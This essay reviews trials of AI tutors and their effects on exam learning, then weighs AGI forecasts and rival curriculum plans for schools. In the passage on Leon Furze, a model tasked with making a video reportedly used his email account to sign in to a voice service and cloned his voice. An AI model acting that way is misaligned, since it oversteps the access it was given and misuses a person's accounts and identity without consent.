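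Other studies give the idea better support. The teaching prompt raised GPT-4o's score on MathTutorBench from 50% to 82%, a far larger gain than the Llama models got from size. A revised prompt improved 10 of Lane and Kageler's 11 models, and every model in Ai2's test did better with fuller instructions. But Hardy and Kim found that the choice of prompt made little reliable difference. The results may differ because the tasks differ. An instruction can get a model to ask a question before it explains, but is less likely to help it identify which lessons lead to learning, especially if the people who wrote the instruction are unsure themselves.

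A proper test would use several sizes of one model family and give each size both a thin and a full specification. Each student would work with one of these tutors for a few weeks, then take an exam without it. If students with larger models did better under either specification, scaling would deserve more credit than its critics give it. If the specification explained most of the difference in scores, a school could get more from a cheap model with good instructions than from the newest model without them.

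## Do students learn more when they use these models?

Most trials with students test one AI tutor at a time, so they provide little direct evidence about model size. But unlike the tutoring tests, they measure learning outcomes. Good trials are scarce. Benjamin Riley's essay *The 50 Percent Problem* cites a Stanford review in which only about 20 of more than 800 studies of AI in education could show cause and effect.

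Researchers usually report results in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely students' scores are spread. A gain of 0.2 SD would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile.

### One model in two designs

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describe a trial with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. The journal PNAS published the study in 2025. The students had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's curriculum. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on set problems, and then they took an exam on very similar problems without notes or laptops. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise in one of three ways:

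- The control group had only textbooks and notes.
- The "GPT Base" group could also chat with GPT-4, which had instructions to help the student solve the problem.
- The "GPT Tutor" group used GPT-4 through the same chat window, but with much longer instructions. The model had to ask for the student's own work first, give hints, and never give the full solution. Teachers also supplied it with the correct solution and a list of common mistakes.

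In one problem, students had to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The answer is 2x − 3y + 13 = 0. GPT Tutor's instructions for this problem were to start by asking what the student knew about the slopes of parallel lines, and to watch for students who thought the slope was 2 instead of 2/3.

| Group | Practice score | Exam score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 28% | 32% |
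| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by about half but lowered exam scores by 5 percentage points, which is 17% of the control group's average, or about 0.19 standard deviations. The margin of error for that drop runs from 1 to 10 points. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores and made no measurable difference to exam scores. Students who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better on the exam.

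GPT-4 was weak at math by today's standards. When Bastani and colleagues asked GPT Base for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. But the exam results suggest that a more accurate model would not have helped students learn more. If wrong explanations had misled the students, they should have done worse on exam problems that matched the ones GPT-4 got wrong. The researchers found no clear sign of this for errors of logic, and concluded that students had mostly copied the answers.

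Their analysis also shows roughly how a perfectly accurate GPT Base would have affected students. On problems that GPT-4 always solved, GPT Base raised practice scores by about 36 points, as much as GPT Tutor did. On the matching exam problems, students who had used GPT Base still scored an estimated 3.5 points below the control group, although chance could explain a gap that small. A more accurate model would therefore have raised practice scores considerably without teaching the students more.

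Both groups used GPT-4, so model size can't explain the difference between them. Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor had the teachers' solutions and an instruction to withhold answers, and the trial doesn't show how much each one mattered. A current model would not need the solutions, but it would still need the instruction.

Students don't necessarily learn more from a tutor built for teaching. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial in which programming students used either ChatGPT or Iris, a tutor of this kind. Both groups did better than the control group on the exercise, but neither learned more. On a supervised test, the ChatGPT group differed from the control group by −0.01 standard deviations and the Iris group by −0.07.

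### A physics tutor at Harvard

The largest gains come from an introductory physics course. *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024; published in Scientific Reports in 2025) compared an AI tutor with the course's normal classes in a trial of 194 students. Over two weeks, each student learned one topic from the tutor at home and another in class, and took a test after each lesson. Students scored between 0.73 and 1.3 standard deviations higher after learning from the tutor, and they spent less time on the lesson.

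The classes were a demanding comparison. Harvard's physics students work on problems together in this course rather than just listening to lectures. The instructor gives feedback as they work and short explanations after they have struggled for a while. KQED reports that Kestin gave the tutor the same activities and feedback notes he planned to use in class, and told it to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer.

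So a good deal of an experienced teacher's preparation went into the tutor. Students could also go at their own pace, which they can't do in a class, and the trial doesn't separate that advantage from the quality of the tutoring. The more serious limitations are that the trial covered only two lessons, that the tests came soon afterwards, and that the students had got into Harvard. Riley dismisses the result partly because the trial was small, which is a weaker objection because an effect this large shows up clearly in a small sample.

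### Human tutors with AI help

Google's LearnLM team and the British company Eedi tried a more cautious arrangement in five secondary schools. Their report, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), covers 165 students aged 13 to 15 over seven weeks. Students who got a mathematics question wrong on Eedi's website received either a written hint or a chat with a tutor, depending on their group. A random draw decided whether the human tutor wrote the messages alone or supervised a version of LearnLM based on Gemini 2.0 Flash. In supervised sessions, the tutor could approve, edit or replace each message before the student saw it.

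| Outcome | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with supervisor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corrected the mistake on the next try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Solved some question on the topic after help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Solved the first question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row matters most, because the students had no help with that question before they answered it. LearnLM's advantage over human tutors was 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +12.4. The team estimates a 93.6% probability that the advantage is real, which is encouraging but far from settled. Students in the tutoring group could get both kinds of session, so the trial can't show the effect of months with only one kind.

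Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* says the results suggest that AI can be a reliable instructional tool on its own, but the trial did not test that. Tutors sent 76.4% of LearnLM's messages with at most two characters changed, and they found only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts. They made larger changes to the rest of the messages, most often to adjust the pace. LearnLM kept asking good questions after students had run out of patience, so a person often had to decide when to stop, which is part of teaching. One tutor described a child who had the right answer, knew why, and just wanted to leave.

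Tutor CoPilot, a system from Stanford researchers, suggests what a human tutor might say next, based on how expert teachers think about a student's difficulty. In a randomised trial with more than 700 tutors and 1,000 students from underserved communities, students whose tutors had the system were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic. The gain was 9 points for students of lower-rated tutors. Tutors who used it asked more probing questions and gave less generic praise. The system cost about $20 per tutor per year. This seems a sensible division of work, because the model can supply knowledge that a weak tutor lacks, while the tutor is better at dealing with a bored child.

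### Chinese students with their own chatbots

In all these trials, somebody chose the tool for the students. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) examines what happens when students choose for themselves, following 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China over 30 months. The share using generative AI rose from almost zero in 2022 to around 80% by June 2025.

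*Study finds AI boosted homework scores 18%—then tanked exam results 20%* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives the two numbers that most news stories repeated. Both are correct, but they are percentages of the average score of students who had not started using AI, not percentage points. If that average were 70 marks out of 100, a 20% fall would bring a student down to 56. Homework also took less time, about 45 minutes per assignment, down from 64.

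The researchers did not assign anyone to use AI. They estimated its effect by comparing changes over the same months:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{users}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{never-users}}$$

Suppose a group of students starts using AI in March, and its average exam score falls from 100 in February to 80 in August. If the average for students who never used AI stays at 100, the estimated effect is −20 points. This estimate is valid only if both groups' scores would have changed in the same way without AI. The two groups' scores moved together before the users started, which is good evidence for this assumption but can't prove it.

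The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* suggests that parents' absence could bias the estimate. Many Chinese parents move away for work, and their children's results often suffer. If some of those children also started using AI at that point, the estimate would count part of the harm as an effect of AI. Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five students ever saw their results fall by more than 20% within six months while not using AI. So such events can't explain most of the effect, though they could make it look somewhat larger than it is. The estimate also relies on starting dates that students reported themselves in June 2025. Teachers told them to check when they had registered for each tool, but nobody verified that they did.

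The 20% fall is still surprising because it equals 1.4 SD, which is very large for education research. It is this large partly because the researchers averaged marks across seven to nine subjects, and these averages vary less between students than marks in one subject do. In mathematics alone, the fall was 22%, or 0.84 SD. The study describes its results as similar to the 17% fall in Turkey, but the Turkish fall was only 0.19 SD, less than a quarter of the Chinese fall in mathematics.

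The loss of homework time was also small, at 5% to 6% of the hours students spent learning each week. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that the students probably had AI do other schoolwork as well, and got less out of lessons because they had practised less. Both explanations are plausible, but the study did not measure either.

Other results fit the explanation that students had stopped doing the work. Students who used AI for up to an hour a week lost about 5%, and those who used it for five hours or more lost about 30%. After more than five months, 81% of users finished their homework faster than the quickest non-users, and they got high marks for homework but low marks in exams. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users did about as well in exams. This last comparison isn't causal, because the students who kept working may have differed in other ways, such as having stricter parents.

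Scores on high school and university entrance exams fell more slowly. The often-quoted falls of 24% and 18% apply to students who had used AI for at least two years. Among all users in June 2025, scores fell by about 7% on average. Entrance exams cover several years of material, so a student who started using AI in January had learned most of it before then.

Riley calls this the 50 percent problem because he reads the study as showing that half of all students handed their homework over to AI completely. That figure covers only users with more than five months' experience, so the share of all students is lower. The study better supports his broader warning. The researchers estimate that AI had reduced the county's average exam score by 9.9% by June 2025, and many students had started using it too recently to show the full effect.

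### Getting students to use a tutor

Strömberg and colleagues note that AI tutors that hold back answers were already available in China, often for free, and that most students didn't choose them. A trial in a supervised classroom can therefore hide the risk that students may ignore a good tutor or use something else that gives them the answer.

In 2024 Laurence Holt of the XQ Institute, an American education organisation, argued that the gains reported for online mathematics programs, an older kind of educational software, often apply only to the 5% of students who use them as intended. If a tutoring program raised scores by 0.3 standard deviations (SD) for those students and did nothing for the rest, the average gain would be 0.015 SD, which almost no trial could detect.

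Khanmigo had the same problem. Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, predicted in a 2023 TED talk that AI would give every student a personal tutor. By 2026 he had acknowledged that many students made little use of the chatbot. Dan Meyer, a former mathematics teacher who writes about classroom technology, has long argued that using a chatbot is too demanding for students who are stuck. They have to notice that they are confused, put the confusion into words and want to type it to a machine. Many would rather have the attention of a teacher or a classmate.

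A more capable model can help with part of this. It can make sense of a badly worded question or a photograph of half-finished work, though it still can't answer questions that students never ask.

Education Next's *11th Grader Takes An AI Tutoring Deep Dive* describes a 16-year-old who taught himself some statistics with GPT and Claude and preferred this to other ways of studying alone. The article argues that AI tutoring mostly benefits students who are already strong and want to learn the subject. The Chinese results suggest that being strong isn't enough, since the best third of students lost 24% on exams and the weakest third lost 16%. Those students had homework to hand in, whereas the 16-year-old had chosen to learn statistics.

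A trial in Taipei dealt with the problem by not waiting for students to ask. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 770 students at ten high schools who took a five-month Python course. Everyone had the same lessons and the same chatbot, which withheld answers until a student had made a serious effort. Half worked through a fixed series of exercises from easy to hard. For the other half, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each new exercise.

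The algorithm kept a running estimate of each student's mastery. It tracked whether answers were right, but because nearly everyone's first attempt at a programming problem fails, it also used a language model to count serious attempts and judge the student's conversations with the chatbot. A student who asks what a variable represents is probably learning more than one who writes "Please tell me the answer". The algorithm then simulated several possible series of problems and picked the next problem from the best one.

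Students with the adaptive series scored 0.15 SD higher on a written exam without AI, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Chung and colleagues say this equals 6 to 9 months of schooling by some estimates, but that comparison is odd because the whole course was shorter than that and the gain came from changing only the order of problems. The gain itself is solid, and it seems to have come from keeping students engaged. It also helped that students had to solve each problem before moving on and could use the certificate in college applications.

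### Do stronger models produce more learning?

The table lists the main trials on this question. The last column gives each trial's result on work that students did without help.

| Trial | Model | Length | What differed between groups | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bastani and colleagues | GPT-4 | Four sessions | GPT Base or no AI | −0.19 SD |
| Bastani and colleagues | GPT-4 | Four sessions | GPT Tutor or no AI | −0.01 SD |
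| Kestin and colleagues | GPT-4 | Two lessons | AI tutor or active class | +0.73 to +1.3 SD |
| LearnLM and Eedi | Gemini 2.0 Flash, trained further | Seven weeks | Supervised AI or human tutor | +5.5 points |
| Chung and colleagues | The same chatbot for everyone | Five months | Adaptive or fixed problems | +0.15 SD |

None of these trials gave one group a stronger model than another. The models are also old, and GPT-4 is far behind those of late 2026. The trials do show that results can range from harmful to very good with models of roughly the same generation. Some of that range comes from differences in students, subjects and comparison groups rather than in design. Only the Turkish and Taipei trials changed the design while keeping the other conditions the same, and the change made a difference in both.

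*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* reports on an English programme for 759 secondary students in Nigeria. Students who practised with a chatbot in extra sessions after school gained 0.24 SD on a test of English and 0.21 SD on their regular school exam. The programme clearly worked, but the control group didn't attend these sessions, so some of the gain may have come from the additional practice, which a stronger model wouldn't change.

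*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (Fan, Ke and colleagues, 2026) combined 36 studies of university students and found an average gain of 0.50 SD. The average gain was 0.46 SD in studies that used GPT-3.5 and 0.33 SD in those that used the more capable GPT-4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On this evidence the more capable model did not produce more learning, but the comparison is weak because the studies also differed in their students, courses and tests.

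Teaching method was the only one of seven factors that showed a clear effect in that analysis. Students who worked with AI in groups gained the most, about 1.03 SD. However, if the seven factors were independent, there would be roughly a one in four chance of finding at least one effect that clear by luck. Also, two thirds of the measurements were students' ratings of themselves, and the Turkish students had been wrong about how much they learned.

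*A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification* (2025) also found gains in knowledge and skills, averaging 0.90 SD when the model acted as a tutor and 0.44 SD when students used it as a passive tool. But a meta-analysis can't correct weaknesses in the studies it combines. Chung and colleagues examined the 44 studies of learning performance in one earlier review and found that 31 lasted eight weeks or less, with a median of only about 36 students in each group.

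*StudentBench* (2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. It measured how much students improved on practice tests for the GRE, a graduate school admissions exam, after a session with one of 12 AI tutors, a human tutor or no tutor. Overall, the gains from AI and human tutoring were statistically equivalent. The cost of raising a student's score by one percentage point varied markedly among the AI tutors, so a school that paid for the most expensive one would not necessarily get the most learning for its money.

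In the mathematics part, tutors that replied faster had more engaged students, who got more practice problems right and improved more. The researchers did not assign reply speeds at random, so this is only a correlation. If faster replies do cause more learning, some of the methods that have made models more capable could reduce it by slowing them down. A model that reasons for a minute before each reply may give a better hint, but the student may have stopped paying attention by then. The final test also came straight after the tutoring, so it did not measure what students remembered a month later.

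### A trial that could settle it

The test suggested above for educational agents, which varies both a model's size and its specification, would also suit these tutors. Four groups would cover each combination of model (small or large) and setup (plain chatbot or carefully designed tutor), and a control group would use no AI. Researchers should assign whole classes at random, because classmates would otherwise share their tools. All four versions should reply at the same speed, unless the researchers want to count slower replies as a drawback of the larger model.

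The trial should last a school year and end with a supervised exam. Some months later, students should take another exam with problems of a kind they have not practised. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* finds that evidence is especially thin on whether students remember what they learned and whether they can apply it to something new. The researchers should count every student in the results, including those who never open the tutor, and record how much each one uses it. Otherwise a tutor that only suits keen students would look better than it is.

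Suppose both plain chatbots lower exam scores by 0.2 SD, while the small tutor raises them by 0.1 SD and the large tutor by 0.3 SD. The larger model would then improve scores by 0.2 SD, but only with the tutor design. Supporters and critics of scaling would both be partly right, and a school would know to get the design right first. If the large plain chatbot instead did as well as the large tutor, the critics would be wrong about what scaling leaves out.

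Such a trial would have to be big. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

students in each. For a difference of 0.1 SD, that is nearly 1,600 per group, or almost 8,000 students in five groups. Earlier test scores can reduce the number, but assigning whole classes increases it again, because students in one class tend to get similar results. The British trial had 74 students in its tutoring group.

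The models would also be out of date by the time the results appeared, but this would matter less than in a trial of a single product, which schools would eventually be unable to buy. If the larger model added little to learning in every design, there would be less reason to expect the next one to add much.

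## Should schools plan on scaling reaching general intelligence?

A trial like that would help a school choose a tutor, but not decide what to teach. Some educators think the progress of AI should settle that, because children need a different curriculum if machines are about to match people at intellectual work. Critics of scaling reply that schools can't determine what children should learn from a forecast of AI capability alone. A school would also have to judge how such machines would change work and daily life, and decide what it wants education to achieve.

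### What forecasters expect

The AI research association AAAI (2025) surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field. Of the 475 people who took part, 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Asked about "scaling up current AI approaches", 76% said it was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. Fortune (2025) reported this result alongside Dario Amodei's remark that AGI could come as early as 2026.

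Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body, so the 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people. "Current approaches" is also vague. In early 2025 it could have meant only bigger models and more text, or also reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

The bigger problem for a school is that the question is about a method, not a date. Someone who expects the one idea AGI still needs to arrive in 2028 would give the same answer as someone who thinks AGI is impossible. The survey does suggest what many researchers thought was missing. About 62% estimated that symbolic techniques, which apply explicit rules, would have to make up at least half of a system that reasons as well as people. Brodsky reports in *Beyond big models* that Francesca Rossi, then AAAI's president, also favours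 combining rules with neural networks.

Demis Hassabis is more confident in present methods. He puts the odds that one or two big ideas are missing at roughly even, but those odds don't come with a date either. In Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis*, he says he can't imagine today's components turning out to be a dead end, though he lists continual learning, long-term reasoning, parts of memory and consistency as unsolved. He told Big Technology that a system should store only what is important, as the brain does.

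The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives dates. The institute surveyed its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and 264 of the experts and superforecasters had also answered the first round in 2025. Superforecasters are people with unusually accurate forecasting records. Most of them qualified by finishing in the top 2% of a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

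The question had two parts. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year they would expect this, assuming it happens. AGI here means an AI system on sale to customers that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
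- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance before 2100 and, if it happens, a median year of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. It is easy to read 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not, but that leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't arrive this century. The overall chance by year t is

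$$P(\text{AGI by } t) = P(\text{AGI before 2100}) \times P(\text{by } t \mid \text{before 2100})$$

| Year | Experts' chance, if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

Based on these figures, the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057. This is approximate because the person who gave the median answer to one part of the question may not have given the median answer to the other.

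### Why the dates depend on the wording

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American policy research organisation RAND, reviews the main forecasting methods. Language models wrote most of the text, and the researchers directed the work and checked every citation. The report's most striking example comes from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which questioned 2,778 AI researchers. Their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour.

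Sarma and colleagues suggest that the second milestone also requires businesses to adopt the machines, which would explain some of the gap. But they also attribute the gap to framing, since people seem to give later dates when asked about whole jobs. Even with the same definition, answers differed by 10 to 15 years depending on the framing.

Researchers make further choices when they turn the answers into a single date. In the AI Impacts surveys, each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that researchers must fit a curve to each person's pairs and then combine the curves. Many curves pass near the same three points but differ elsewhere.

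The forecasting site Metaculus gives a much earlier date, about 2033. It needs checkable criteria, which Sarma and colleagues think set a lower bar for AGI than many definitions do. They also distinguish between the first system with an ability, its widespread use, and its effects on society. So a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

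Forecasts also change quickly. In 2020, Metaculus's forecast for general intelligence was about 2070. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) follows named forecasters and finds that only one moved their date earlier during 2025, while everyone who updated between January and April 2026 did. A school that had followed these forecasts would have revised its plans in opposite directions within about a year.

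Recent forecasts have often underestimated how fast AI would improve. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted the longest software task that a model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median forecasts of all three groups, including members of the public, were between 3 and 4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. In a 2025 round, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30%. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced a computer-checked proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis.

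These misses are a reason to take early dates more seriously, though an AI that can prove theorems may still be far from doing every desk job. Limited data also suggest that people have long put AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked, which is another reason for caution. The 2047 date given in 2023 and the 2050 date given in 2026 were both 24 years away at the time.

### What educators want to change

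Stefan Bauschard, who writes the newsletter Education Disrupted, wants schools to prepare for machines that match or surpass people. In *The US Government Has Been Advised to Be Prepared for AGI*, he applies to schools RAND's earlier advice that the American government prepare for AGI even though its arrival date is uncertain. Students would memorise less and spend more time on projects in which they direct teams of AI agents. They would move on once they had mastered the material rather than at the end of the school year. Teachers would design lessons, act as mentors and step in when students lose motivation.

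Bauschard (2026), in *Students Don’t Have Cell Phones. Or Screens. Or Jobs*, complains about how much energy schools put into banning phones. He cites a Harvard study of about 3.3 million students in which strict phone rules improved a year's progress by only about 0.01 standard deviations. He asks whether even a large gain would matter if the economy no longer rewards what the tests measure.

Bauschard is right that schools can't rule out general intelligence arriving early, but his curriculum fits a future in which very capable AI still needs human managers. Directing AI agents is desk work, so a machine that met the Forecasting Research Institute's definition would do it better than most graduates.

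Rick Hess of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, takes the opposite view. In *AI Changes NOTHING About What Students Need to Learn*, he points to earlier predictions about the skills workers would need. In 1989 a former American labour official thought it silly for students to dissect frogs when they could be learning about photocopiers and fax machines. In 2000 a federal commission named technical support, database administration and programming as the hottest jobs in computing. Programming jobs fell by 60% between 2001 and 2019.

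Hess would have schools keep teaching literature, history, geometry and the periodic table. He argues that people need such knowledge to use AI well, because they can't find the mistakes in an answer about a subject they don't know.

Hess's examples are a good reason not to replace biology with lessons on the newest tool, but they don't show that the present curriculum is the best one. The argument about mistakes also weakens as machines make fewer of them. Hess also thinks these subjects help people understand the world and become independent adults, which is a reason to teach them that doesn't depend on jobs or on how good AI becomes.

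The psychologist Howard Gardner disagrees with Hess. A Harvard publication had quoted him as saying that by 2050 children would need only a few years of the basics. He explained his view more fully to Hess in *Keeping an Open—and Optional—Mind About AI*. Every child would still master reading, writing, mathematics and basic coding, with teachers and classmates. From about the age of 10, children would follow their own interests with the help of AI, coaches and one another.

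Gardner expects AI to become so good at mastering subjects, combining information and creating new things that these will become optional for people. He thinks respect for others and ethical judgement must stay human, so young people should still spend a lot of time together and work on moral problems.

His plan relies on AI that teaches better than the most gifted teacher, which he believes is coming. He accepts that people exaggerated what earlier classroom technology would do, but says he is confident this time is different. The trials so far give mixed support at best. Some carefully designed tutors worked well, but the Chinese students who chose their own tools mostly learned less. A plan that gives 10-year-olds more freedom needs AI that works for children who would rather not study.

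Daisy Christodoulou, of the assessment company No More Marking, expects AI to spread through office work and uses it in her own. But in *Education isn't working* (2025), she argues that using AI in class is a bad way to prepare for those jobs. Workers want to finish a task quickly, whereas learners want to become able to do it. She describes a plumber who glances at a tangle of pipes, turns a couple of washers and fixes the problem in a minute. A trainee who spent all day glancing at pipes would never learn to do the same. A lawyer who makes a few vital changes to an AI draft also relies on years of practice, much of it on small exercises that look nothing like the finished job.

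The Turkish trial, in which students practised with GPT-4 and then did worse without it, fits her argument. Her forecast that people will keep overseeing AI has weaker support. She cites an analysis that found technology had eliminated only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 American census, elevator operator. But the machines of that period each did only a few tasks, so they are weak evidence about a machine that could do nearly all of them. Her point about learning doesn't depend on this forecast, because if a school wants students to be able to write, they have to practise writing, whatever AI can do.

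The Australian educator Leon Furze is more concerned with the AI that already exists. Furze (2026) says in *We Can't Understand What We Can't See* that teachers underestimate it because most use free or school versions, which are much weaker than the best models. At one school, some teachers were still trying to write "AI-proof" assignments after watching models complete assessments in most subjects. For a talk, Furze asked GPT-6.1 Sol to make an impressive video and went to bed. The model worked for almost three hours, then used his email account to sign in to a voice service and narrated the video in a copy of his voice.

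Even so, Furze calls AI normal educational technology and expects schools to adopt it slowly. *Addressing the Reality Gap* (Fournier and Łodzikowski, 2026) describes the same difference in speed. The share of American schoolteachers using AI for work rose from 18% in autumn 2023 to 60% in the 2024–25 school year. Yet in the first half of 2025, more than 80% of students said their teachers had not explicitly taught them how to use it.

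Schools can respond to AI without predicting whether scaling will produce general intelligence. If a model can already write a take-home essay, the essay is poor evidence of what a student can do.

### A child who starts school in 2026

Suppose a girl starts school at five in 2026 and leaves in 2039. The expert panel's figures give about a 20% chance that AGI arrives before she leaves, a 60% chance that it arrives later this century and a 20% chance that it doesn't arrive by 2100. The table compares three curricula, using 2033 as an example of an early arrival date for AGI and 2050 as a late one.

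| Curriculum | AGI in 2033, when she is 12 | AGI in 2050, when she is 29 | No AGI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broad academic subjects until 18, mostly without AI | Little advantage in desk work, but she understands more of the world | She can check AI's work in her first jobs | She can do so throughout her career |
| Projects with AI agents from an early age, with less memorising | The agents no longer need her direction | Useful if she keeps up with new tools | Useful, but she may lack the knowledge to find mistakes |
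| Basics until 10, then her own interests | Suits this future if she stays motivated | Depends heavily on what she chose | The same risk for her whole career |

Even in the early case, desk jobs might not disappear at once. The panel's definition allows AGI to cost five times as much as a person. If a bookkeeper costs $30 an hour and the machine costs $150 for the same work, most employers will keep the bookkeeper until the price falls. Sarma and colleagues note that American factories took two to four decades to get the full benefit of electricity, but that software can spread much faster, as when ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months.

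The AI projects look weakest across the three futures, at least if they replace other subjects. GPT-3 was only six years old in 2026, and a girl who learns to direct the agents of 2027 will leave school 12 years later. A short course in her last two years could use the tools available then and would take little time from other subjects.

The choice between the broad curriculum and following her own interests is harder. Let p be the chance that AGI arrives before she leaves school. Let G be how much better off she would be with her own interests if it does, and L how much worse off if it doesn't. Her own interests are the better choice when

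$$\frac{G}{L} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

If p is 20%, the gain has to be more than four times the loss. If the panel's forecast is too slow again and p is really 50%, the gain only has to be larger than the loss.

The forecast determines the right-hand side, but G and L depend on what people value. A parent who cares most about a secure career will set L high. Someone who thinks eight more years of compulsory lessons are a burden in themselves will set it low, or may see no loss at all, and would then choose Gardner's plan whatever the forecast. Hess would probably say that G is negative, because an educated person has a better life even in a world without desk jobs. He would keep the broad curriculum however soon he expected AGI. Sarma and colleagues make the general point that people who accept the same forecast can still choose differently because they have different aims and tolerate different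 risks.

The broad curriculum is easier to change later, an advantage that doesn't depend on these values. If AGI arrives when the girl is 12, she can drop subjects and follow her interests, but if she stops mathematics at 10 and AGI doesn't arrive, she will find it much harder to start again at 16. Sarma and colleagues recommend keeping this kind of flexibility and deciding in advance what evidence would change the plan.

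They also suggest that education policy can follow changes in the economy, which come later than new AI abilities and leave more time to respond. This approach works better for the last years of school than for the first. If employers began to replace office workers in 2036, the girl would be 15, and her school could still change her remaining courses but not the ten years she had already spent there. It makes sense to keep the early years fairly stable and review the later ones every few years, based on what recent leavers are doing and the results of AI tutor trials.

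Some parts of schooling are worth keeping in all three futures. Even Gardner, who wants the biggest change, would keep reading, writing, mathematics and time with other children. Supervised exams remain useful as long as anyone wants to know what a student can do alone. Practising a skill without AI makes sense whenever the skill itself is worth having, though people will disagree about which skills those are.

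They will also disagree about how much say a 10-year-old should have, and about whose interests come first. A keen student might learn more by leaving the class to study genetics with a good AI tutor, while another student given the same freedom might learn almost nothing. Applying the same rule to both would either hold the first back or fail the second. A school could treat them differently, but then somebody has to judge which students would learn well on their own when they are only 10.
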